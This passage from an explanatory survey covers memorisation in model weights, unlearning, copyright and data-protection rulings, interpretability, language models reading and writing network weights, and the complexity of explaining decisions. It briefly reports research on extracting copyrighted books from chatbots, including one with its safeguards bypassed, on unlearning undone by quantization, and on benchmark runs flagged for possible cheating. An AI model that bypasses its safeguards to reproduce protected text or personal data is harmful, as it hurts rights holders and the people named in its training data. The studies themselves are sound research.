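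Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for every token of training text. The model can't have stored more than a tiny part of that text word for word, but it has plenty of room for passages that appeared in it many times.

### Getting training text back out

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 samples to which the model seemed to assign unusually high probability. They confirmed that 604 of these contained memorised training text, including some people's names and contact details.

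Researchers with access to a model's weights can give it 50 tokens from a book and calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, without sampling until the passage appears. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They found that for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce the next 50 tokens at least half the time, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each correct token. The model had memorised far less of most other books.

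Commercial chatbots have filters and training that discourage such copying. Even so, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 76.8% of the same book nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet yielded 95.8% with its safeguards bypassed, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. The weights may contain the text even when the figure is low, because the model may only be refusing to continue.

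### Why unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place

A language model does not keep each training example in a separate row that can be deleted, as a nearest-neighbour model does, and retraining it without the unwanted text costs too much to do for every removal request. Developers therefore use unlearning, which usually means training the finished model a little further so that it stops giving certain answers.

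In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that can't be deduced from one another, then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the rest recovered to 88% of its original level. The retraining contained no information about those facts, so the weights must still have held them.

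In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. They did this without any training, only by rounding the model's weights, as developers often do to save memory. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. These methods change each weight so little that rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values may round to 0.4.

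Leaving the text out of training works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on that material. They could still use the same information if it appeared in the prompt, so filtering limits what the weights store but doesn't stop a model from using what it finds with a search tool.

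### Do weights contain copies?

Courts have had to decide whether storage of this kind is copying. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a named song, produced long passages almost unchanged. OpenAI argued that its models hold statistical patterns, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

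On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled largely for GEMA. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court held that any lasting record from which the lyrics can be recovered is a reproduction, even if it consists of probability values. GEMA didn't have to show which weights stored which line. Doing so would have been nearly impossible, given how hard it is to locate even a single fact. The judges also held that the EU exception for text and data mining covers temporary analysis but not permanent copies in a model, as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports. They found OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI has appealed and says the court misunderstood how models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026).

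A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of pictures, including Getty's. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its main claims. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty could not show that any training took place in Britain, and that Stability had agreed to block the prompts behind the disputed outputs. The remaining question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model there. The judge accepted that such a copy could be intangible, but found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

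The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts started from different facts. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that both sides in London agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training images. The judge therefore did not have to decide what follows when a model can reproduce a work almost exactly. Such reproduction was the central evidence in Munich. Getty has appealed to the Court of Appeal, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as ongoing on 23 November 2026.

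The Munich court went further in July 2026 and ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages in another case brought by GEMA, as Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema*. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail but still contains the work. The comparison fits songs that a model can reproduce, but it is a poor fit for the rest of the training data, because an MP3 file is made to play back the whole recording, while a model has room for only a small share of what it was trained on.

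The EU's highest court has not yet settled the matter. Its Advocate General considered a Hungarian publisher's case against Google in a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that the Advocate General thought the questions about training were hypothetical in that case, but that the mining exception would in principle cover training. A court could accept this and still follow the Munich ruling on the lyrics, since permission to analyse a text need not include permission to keep a copy of it.

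### Personal data in weights

The same question arises in data protection law. If a model's weights contain personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to the model itself as well as to its training files. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a more cautious position that December in its Opinion 28/2024.

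The Board decided that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and have to examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal training data directly from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A developer who wants to show that a model is anonymous therefore has to test it against extraction attacks, and one who relies on unlearning would need to show that the data don't return after retraining or rounding. If a developer has used personal data unlawfully, the Opinion allows authorities to order corrections and, in serious cases, the deletion of the whole model.

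## Reading algorithms from network weights

A model has to learn each arbitrary fact separately, but a network trained on arithmetic can learn a procedure that also works for sums outside its training data. In a few small networks, researchers have recovered such a procedure from the weights.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is addition modulo 113, in which the count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right but failed on the rest, as a model that had only memorised its examples would. After thousands more training steps, it got the other pairs right too.

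The researchers found that the trained network adds in three steps:

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa and represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, which places the numbers around a circle. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 3.19° apart, so 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°.
2. It adds the angles by computing cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) in a similar way. In the example, the angles add up to 477.9°. This is the same direction as 117.9°, the position of 37, so the count wraps around without any extra step.
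3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so the score is just a weighted sum.

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. But with k = 1, the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998, almost a tie. The network avoids this by adding up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer, 37, scores 5 and 38 scores −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, score only 2.59.

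Several kinds of evidence support this reading. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus waves at up to 56 frequencies, but the network's embedding weights use only a handful of those frequencies. The cosine formula with five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers replaced the real scores with the formula's, the error on unseen pairs fell. When they removed frequencies one at a time, removing any of the five made the network perform worse, while removing any other did no harm. This last test matters most because, unlike a probe, it shows that the network depends on the pattern.

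The formula leaves 5% of the variation unexplained. Other researchers have since looked for ways to turn recovered algorithms like this one into proofs.

### A second algorithm for the same sums

A similar network can reach the same answers in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on addition modulo 59. Some used the procedure above, which the researchers call the Clock. Others used one called the Pizza, which also places the numbers on a circle but then averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

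The horizontal position of the average is

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

and the vertical position has the same first factor, multiplied by sin(w(a+b)/2). All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network only has to work out which line it is. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos θ| − |sin θ| roughly follows cos 2θ. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The Clock, by contrast, has to multiply cosines and sines that come from different numbers.

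The two procedures can be told apart by their scores. A Pizza network scores an answer c by roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), so its score for the right answer depends on how far apart a and b are. For example, 10 + 10 and 50 + 29 both equal 20 modulo 59. With k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums, but the Pizza gives it 1 for the first and 0.44 for the second. If a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre and provides little information about the sum, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

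Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks used two algorithms in parallel. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another trained on the same data.

### Splitting the weights into components

Nanda and colleagues could recognise the algorithm because they already knew the trigonometry it uses. Nobody knows in advance which algorithms a language model contains, so researchers want a method that automatically finds a network's parts. They use sparse autoencoders to look for parts in the activations, and parameter decomposition to split the weights into parts.

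Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced one version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They look for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

The lender's two-neuron network shows how to use the last requirement to choose between possible splits. Its first-layer weights are (0, 1, 1, 1) for neuron A and (3, 1, 1, 1) for neuron B. The obvious split has one component for each neuron. Another has one component that gives (0, 1, 1, 1) to both neurons and a second that gives (3, 0, 0, 0) to B. Both splits add up to the network's weights.

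For an applicant with only a steady income and a home, the first split needs only B's component, because A is off anyway. The second split needs both of its components, because B gets above zero only if it receives both the 3 points for the income and the 1 for the home. Over all 16 applicants, the first split needs a component 9 times and the second 15 times, so the method would select the first.

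The original method took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) proposed a method that needs less computation. It writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, the kind that ROME adds when it edits a fact. An auxiliary network estimates how much each component matters for a given input. The method then shrinks the components estimated to be unimportant by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. If the output changes, the estimate was wrong and the method corrects it.

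Both papers tested their methods on toy networks in which the researchers knew what the parts should be, so they could check the results. Researchers don't have this knowledge for a language model. Because the methods are designed to keep the number of active components small, they could also wrongly merge two mechanisms that usually work together, as can happen in a sparse autoencoder.

### Training with most weights at zero

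Another option is to make the network easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person can follow them.

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one. To find out how a model chooses the right mark, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it accurate on this task. The remaining circuit used two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and the other distinguishes double marks from single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to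 the end of the string, where the model chooses the closing mark.

Across a set of simple tasks like this, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. According to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, Gao estimated that the model was at most as capable as OpenAI's 2018 model GPT-1, although nobody had compared the two directly. Sparse models may help researchers understand mechanisms that larger models share, but they need too much computation to replace those models.

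### A language model that writes weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model could work on another network's weights without any training procedure. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of simple computer games and asked for the weights of a network that could play them. For Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and break bricks, Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code or testing the result.

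Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment at Britain's Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). The table compares the written networks with trained networks of the same design. For the games, the trained networks come from the MIT team and learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights according to the points it scores.

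| Task | Astra, MIT | Astra, Turing Institute | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 | 25 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 on average | 55 |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | not tested | 50% on average | 97% |

The Breakout comparison is too favorable to Astra. Goworek and colleagues point out that other researchers have trained a network to score 679 on this game, though perhaps under different conditions.

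They also checked whether Astra had remembered a Breakout network from its training data. They asked it for networks that play a mirrored version and an upside-down version of the game, neither of which existed anywhere else. These networks scored 515 on average. The network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra must have worked from the code it received.

### Turning the weights back into a program

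Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original Breakout network are nonzero, and only 6 of its 32 first-layer neurons do anything. Two of them track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its neurons have incoming weights in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so they behave like on/off switches. The network ignores the bricks.

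Large weights make a neuron act like a switch because they make its response very steep. For example, if x and y are whole numbers, max(0, 1000·(x − y)) is 0 when x is at most y and at least 1,000 when x is greater. A designer can use this to encode "if x is greater than y, move right" in a network.

Goworek and colleagues asked two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate a network that Astra had made to play Breakout into Python. The models could analyse the network's weights with code but were not allowed to run it. They worked separately, and each wrote a program in a few minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models also translated networks that played badly, and the resulting programs reproduced those networks' mistakes.

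Ordinary trained networks are much harder to translate. Training leaves nearly all their weights nonzero, with a typical size of 0.08 in the MIT game networks' design. The successful translations therefore show that the written networks contain explicit programs, but not that a model could extract one from a trained network.

Results from earlier models support this view. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, could already write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its networks scored only about 31. Its successor and Astra closed much of that gap by getting better at translating a strategy into weights. Even Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds as much as its programs, so a program is the better choice if the only goal is to play Breakout.

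### Tasks with and without a known procedure

Networks whose weights are written in code rather than trained are particularly good at tasks that already have an exact procedure. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) let Claude agents write a transformer's weights in code, test it on examples and revise it, but did not let them train it. With Opus 5.5, the agents reached 100% accuracy in all 26 runs on 13 tasks, including multiplication, sorting and finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

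For the divisor task, the agent used a method of repeated subtraction that goes back to Euclid. Each step replaces the numbers A and B with |A − B| and the smaller of A and B, which leaves their greatest common divisor unchanged. Starting from 18 and 12, the steps give (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. Each step needs three ReLU neurons, and the network repeats it 1,000 times. The tests covered only three-digit numbers, so they don't show that the network works for larger ones.

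Mehta and colleagues also tested whether these networks were as readable as they looked. One session of Opus 5.5 described each network in at most 200 words, and a new session rebuilt it from the description alone. The rebuilt networks were again 100% accurate on all 13 tasks. A short description would not be enough to rebuild a language model that has memorised millions of facts.

Language tasks were harder. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive contains 1,515 word patterns that the agent wrote by hand and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a word such as "not". On one of four language tasks, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the agents' networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

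The digit test by Goworek and colleagues shows the same limit. They asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, but gave Astra no images. Astra wrote detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and its networks were right 50% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so Astra had turned some general knowledge of digits into weights. But a much simpler method, which compares a new image with the average training image of each digit, was right 82% of the time. Training finds many small regularities in how people write digits, and Astra could not find them without the images.

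### What Astra reads in a trained network

Takehi and colleagues tested reading separately from writing, because a model can write a network without understanding a trained one. They gave Astra the 17,253 weights of networks trained to play four games and asked which game each network played. It named all four correctly without any tools. In the Turing Institute's replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 were right every time, but both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The models were therefore using the weights and not just guessing familiar games.

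The most important weights are in the first layer. Each network receives a 10-by-10 grid with five channels, which the prompt labels by role, such as the player's own piece, moving objects and obstacles. The grid gives 500 inputs, and the first layer has 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights each connect a known kind of object on a known square to a neuron.

During training, a weight changes only if its input is sometimes active. In Breakout, the paddle never leaves the bottom row, so the paddle inputs for every other row stay at zero and their weights keep their small starting values. The size of the weights therefore shows where each kind of object appeared. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to turn the weights into a heatmap, where a person can see Breakout's paddle along the bottom row or Pac-Man's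 maze.

To find out whether Astra reads more than this layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games:

- In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action "do nothing". Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it thought the player collected moles by stepping on them.
- In a reversed Space Invaders, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a moving spaceship and dodges its shots. Astra correctly described a piece moving down past hazards to a target on the bottom row, but never noticed that the spaceship fires the shots. It called the game Frogger all three times.
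- In a shooting game, the player stays in the middle row, and the actions "up" and "down" fire shots. In one attempt out of three, Astra reasoned that a piece that never leaves its row must use those actions for something other than moving. In the other two, it took the targets for things to catch.

Astra is therefore much better at recovering where things happen than what the actions do, although the actions matter more for checking a network's behaviour. In another test, Astra could often tell which of two language models contained a planted fault, but it never identified what the fault did.

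Takehi and colleagues also removed the input and output layers of three small language models and asked Astra about the blocks in between, this time letting it use Python. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra named the training language correctly all six times, but was only 48–62% confident in a choice among three. It did better at finding attention heads that copy earlier text. Using a method that human researchers had already published, it produced a list that matched the measured heads exactly in all three models. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that such abilities probably come from training on earlier human experiments of this kind.

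### Familiar datasets as a source of answers

A model can also answer correctly about a network by using what it already knows about common datasets. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without naming their datasets. The prompts labelled the inputs only as red, green and blue, so they revealed much less than the game prompts.

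Opus correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. It also found a real pattern in the output weights that separates the animals from the vehicles. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs without changing what the network did. Opus still found the two groups, but it named the classes by their usual positions in CIFAR-10, so it mistook the aeroplane output for the bird output.

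Opus still guessed CIFAR-10 after Ahmed scrambled the weights and made the network useless, though Opus's confidence fell from 90% to 45%. Networks with 32-by-32 colour inputs and ten outputs are often trained on that dataset, so the shape alone suggests the answer. Opus also guessed CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. It mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photos, and labelled one output "frog" when that output's main feature responded most strongly to trees.

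Opus's arithmetic was often accurate. From stored averages in one network, it correctly worked out that training had stopped after about three updates. Ahmed concludes that Opus combines local calculations at the first and last layers with its memory of datasets, and doesn't trace the computation in between. These were mostly single runs with one model, and Ahmed didn't test Astra. But the results show why a test of weight reading needs unfamiliar data or rearranged labels, since otherwise a model may reach the right answer with little use of the weights.

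### Repairing a network

Repairs to a network are easier to judge than readings of its weights because researchers can run the network before and after the change. One network in the MIT experiments controlled a car that had to back up before jumping over a ramp, but the car always got stuck. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication study with Claude, reports that Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

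The most widely reported repair concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. After Astra changed 0.016% of its weights, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. To make the repair, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model a limited number of times. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) objected that readers could easily think Astra did this by looking at raw weights, as it had with the games.

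Astra traced the loops to one direction in the activations and subtracted that direction from weights in two layers. Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have done much the same. Maier reports that the share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, which supports the explanation that the edit stopped loops rather than adding mathematical knowledge. In Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the best edit raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

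The MIT team made only one attempt for each limit on model runs, and more runs didn't always help. The mathematics score was 14.1% with 25 runs and 48.1% with 50. The team also didn't compare the edit with easier ways to stop loops, such as changing how the model samples its next word.

### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests agents on 42 tasks that involve reading, writing or repairing network weights. The networks have 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Because an agent could find a repair by trial and error, the benchmark limits and records how often the agent runs the network. It also reorders neurons and makes other changes that preserve the network's function, so an agent can't rely on remembering where a known model stores something.

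The score for an edit is

G · e^(−2.23·D) · (1 − 0.1·u) · (1 − 0.1·E)

where G is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, D is the loss of performance on other tasks, u is the size of the edit, and E is the share of the computing budget used. All four run from 0 to 1. If an agent achieves 80% of the possible improvement but lowers other performance by 0.1, with u = 0.5 and E = 1, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.55. Damage elsewhere costs far more than a large edit.

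The table gives the average scores of the two strongest models.

| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Writing from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repairing | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible repairs | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compressing without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

The repair scores are not directly comparable, because GPT-6.1-sol skipped four tasks about reasoning loops. Of the other models, only Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 scored above zero on any of those four. No agent that tried to repair a language model came close to a repair found by gradient descent.

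In the test of impossible repairs, an agent has to decide whether a model has a blocked skill, as Qwen did, or never learned it. A small edit can help only in the first case. All three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give.

The scores could still rise, because the benchmark gives zero to any run that its automatic checks flag as possible cheating, and nobody had reviewed those runs when Marasini and colleagues published their results. The tasks also differ in how fair they are to the agents. For half of the 42 tasks, the reference solution uses something the agents don't have, such as training on example prompts, so it proves that a good edit exists but not that anyone could find it from the weights alone.

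## How hard it is to explain a decision in each form

Even with a complete copy of a model, computing an explanation of one of its decisions can take too long to be practical. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing forms of model by how hard this computation is. They defined precise questions about a decision and determined how fast the computation needed to answer each one grows with the size of the model.

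### Five questions about one applicant

The applicant (1,0,1,1) has a steady income, a past default, a home and a long-held account. The lender's linear formula gives this applicant 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, and approval requires at least 3.

- *Is a given set of answers a sufficient reason?* The steady income and the home are, because together they already give 3 points. The home and the account are not, because they give only 2.
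- *What is the smallest sufficient reason?* It has two answers, the steady income and either the home or the account. No single answer is enough.
- *What is the minimum change?* One answer. Without the steady income, the total falls to 2 and the lender refuses.
- *How many completions does the model approve?* A completion is one way of filling in the answers that remain open. If we know only that the applicant has a steady income, there are eight completions, and the lender approves seven.
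- *What is the Shapley value of each answer?* This number comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players.

To compute Shapley values for the applicant, suppose the lender learns the four answers in a random order and treats every answer it hasn't yet learned as equally likely to be yes or no. The chance of approval starts at 0.5 and ends at 1. The Shapley value of an answer is the average change in that chance when the lender learns it:

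φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here n is the number of variables, S runs through all sets of the other variables, and v(S) is the chance of approval once the lender knows the answers in S. The steady income gets 5/12, the home and the account get 1/12 each, and the past default gets −1/12. These add up to 0.5, the total rise in the chance of approval. A direct calculation needs v for every set of variables, which means 16 sets for four variables and more than a billion for thirty.

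### Complexity classes in plain words

Complexity theory groups problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, which here includes the stored model.

- *Polynomial time*: the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. If that power is 2, doubling the size quadruples the work. Trying every combination of yes/no answers is not polynomial, because each extra question doubles the work.
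- *NP*: a yes has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Can changing at most three answers reverse this decision?" belongs here, because anyone who finds such a change can confirm it by running the model once.
- *coNP*: a no has such a proof. To show that some answers are not a sufficient reason, it is enough to produce one applicant who shares them and gets the opposite decision.
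- *Σ₂ᵖ*: the question has the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" An example is "Are there three answers that fix the decision whatever the others are?" Even when someone proposes three answers, checking them can be a coNP problem.
- *#P*: the problem is to count solutions, such as the completions that a model approves.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. They expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to be harder still, and #P-complete problems harder than those.

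The table combines the results of Barceló and colleagues with the results for ensembles and Shapley values in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025). The Shapley row is for yes/no decisions and assumes that the input variables are independent.

| Question | Single tree | Linear model | Ensemble of trees or of linear models | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
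| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Count approved completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley value | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-hard | #P-hard |

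Single trees and linear models are never harder to explain than networks, which matches common opinion. But between trees and linear models, neither is easier to explain on every question.

### Why sorting works for linear models

In a linear model, each answer has a fixed effect on the total. Compared with the opposite answer, the applicant's steady income adds 2 points, the home and the account add 1 each, and the past default subtracts 1. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we sort the answers from largest effect to smallest and take them in order until they guarantee approval. The steady income guarantees 2 points, and the home raises this to 3. If the top k answers are not sufficient, no other k answers are, because they guarantee no more points. The same order gives the minimum change, since reversing the top answers lowers the total fastest.

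A tree has no such order, because the effect of one answer depends on the others. Its advantage is that every applicant reaches exactly one leaf. To count the approved completions for a steady income, we add up the applicants at the approving leaves on that side of the tree: 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. To find the minimum change, we count how many of the applicant's answers conflict with the path to each refusing leaf and take the lowest count.

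Removing redundant tests from a path in a decision tree gives a sufficient reason with nothing superfluous, but it may not be the smallest one, because a shorter reason may use features that the path never tests. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete by building trees that encode a known puzzle. The puzzle is to choose as few points as possible in a network of one-way links so that every other point has a link from a chosen one.

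Counting is hard for linear models because different combinations of answers have to be added up. With small whole-number weights, it is enough to keep a running tally of how many applicants have each total. After the lender's four questions, 1, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 1 applicants have totals of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so 8 of the 16 reach 3 points. A hundred questions worth up to 10 points each would need at most 1,001 totals, although there are about 10³⁰ combinations of answers. If the weights have forty digits, nearly every combination may have its own total, making the tally about as long as the list of combinations. The #P-complete entry therefore matters little for a scorecard with small whole-number points. Barceló and colleagues also showed that counts for any linear model can be approximated quickly to any desired accuracy. Under standard assumptions, this is not possible for networks.

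### Why networks are hard

Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera on at least one end of every street. This problem, called vertex cover, is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues showed that a ReLU network can encode any street map. A simple version has one input for each junction, which is 1 if the junction has a camera, and one hidden neuron for each street:

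max(0, 1 − u − v)

Here u and v are the junctions at the two ends of a street. The street's neuron is 1 if neither junction has a camera and 0 otherwise, and the network returns yes if the neurons add up to 0. With no cameras, it returns no. The minimum change that produces a yes is to add the smallest set of cameras that covers every street. For four streets around a square block, that is two cameras at opposite corners.

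A fast method for finding minimum changes in every ReLU network would therefore also solve every camera problem. Some networks are still easy to explain, such as those for small or simple maps.

The example needs only one hidden layer, so the classes in the table don't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues used a finer analysis and found that minimum changes are harder to compute for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result depends on an unproved assumption about complexity classes and on limits to the number of digits in the weights.

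### Two linear models and a few trees

Combining just two linear models can make explanation hard. Suppose one approves totals of at least 1,000 points, the other approves totals of at most 1,000, and the lender requires both to approve. An applicant then needs exactly 1,000 points. Deciding whether any combination of answers gives an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues used subset sum to show that checking a sufficient reason and finding the minimum change are both hard with only two linear models. With five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

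These proofs also rely on weights with many digits. For two models with small whole-number weights, tallying pairs of totals would still be practical. But when an ensemble can contain any number of linear models, counting completions and computing Shapley values remain #P-hard even with small weights.

Decisions are much easier to explain when a model has only a few trees. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, and a computer can check them all. With k trees of m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations, so four of the five questions can be answered in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is hard even for one tree.

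Making the trees smaller doesn't help if there are many of them. A hundred trees with 8 leaves each can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves, and Bassan and colleagues proved that all five questions stay hard even when every tree has a small fixed size. They recommend using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when explanations matter. However, even ten trees with 100 leaves each can have up to 10²⁰ combinations, so the number of trees has to be very small.

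Readable rules can cause similar problems. Ordyniak and colleagues found that some explanations are harder to compute for unordered sets of if-then rules than for trees. They traced many of these results to the difficulty of checking whether a model gives everyone the same answer. One can check a tree by looking at its leaves. Rules can overlap, so checking whether they cover every possible applicant may require searching through combinations of feature values.

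### Questions about the whole model

A global version of a sufficient reason is a set of variables that settles the decision for every applicant. The smallest such set contains every variable that ever affects a decision, which for the lender means all four. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) found that in trees and networks this set is easier to compute than the smallest sufficient reason for one decision, but in linear models it is harder. In a linear model, a variable worth 5 points can affect a decision only if the other answers can bring the total to within 5 points below the threshold, and checking whether they can is close to the subset sum problem.

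An explanation that must guarantee the decision often lists nearly all the variables. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore studies sets of variables that settle the decision with a chosen probability. For a single applicant, knowing more can lower this probability. If we know only that the applicant (1,0,1,1) has a steady income, the probability of approval is 7/8, but if we also know about the past default, it falls to 3/4. A search that removes one variable at a time can therefore stop at a set that is larger than necessary.

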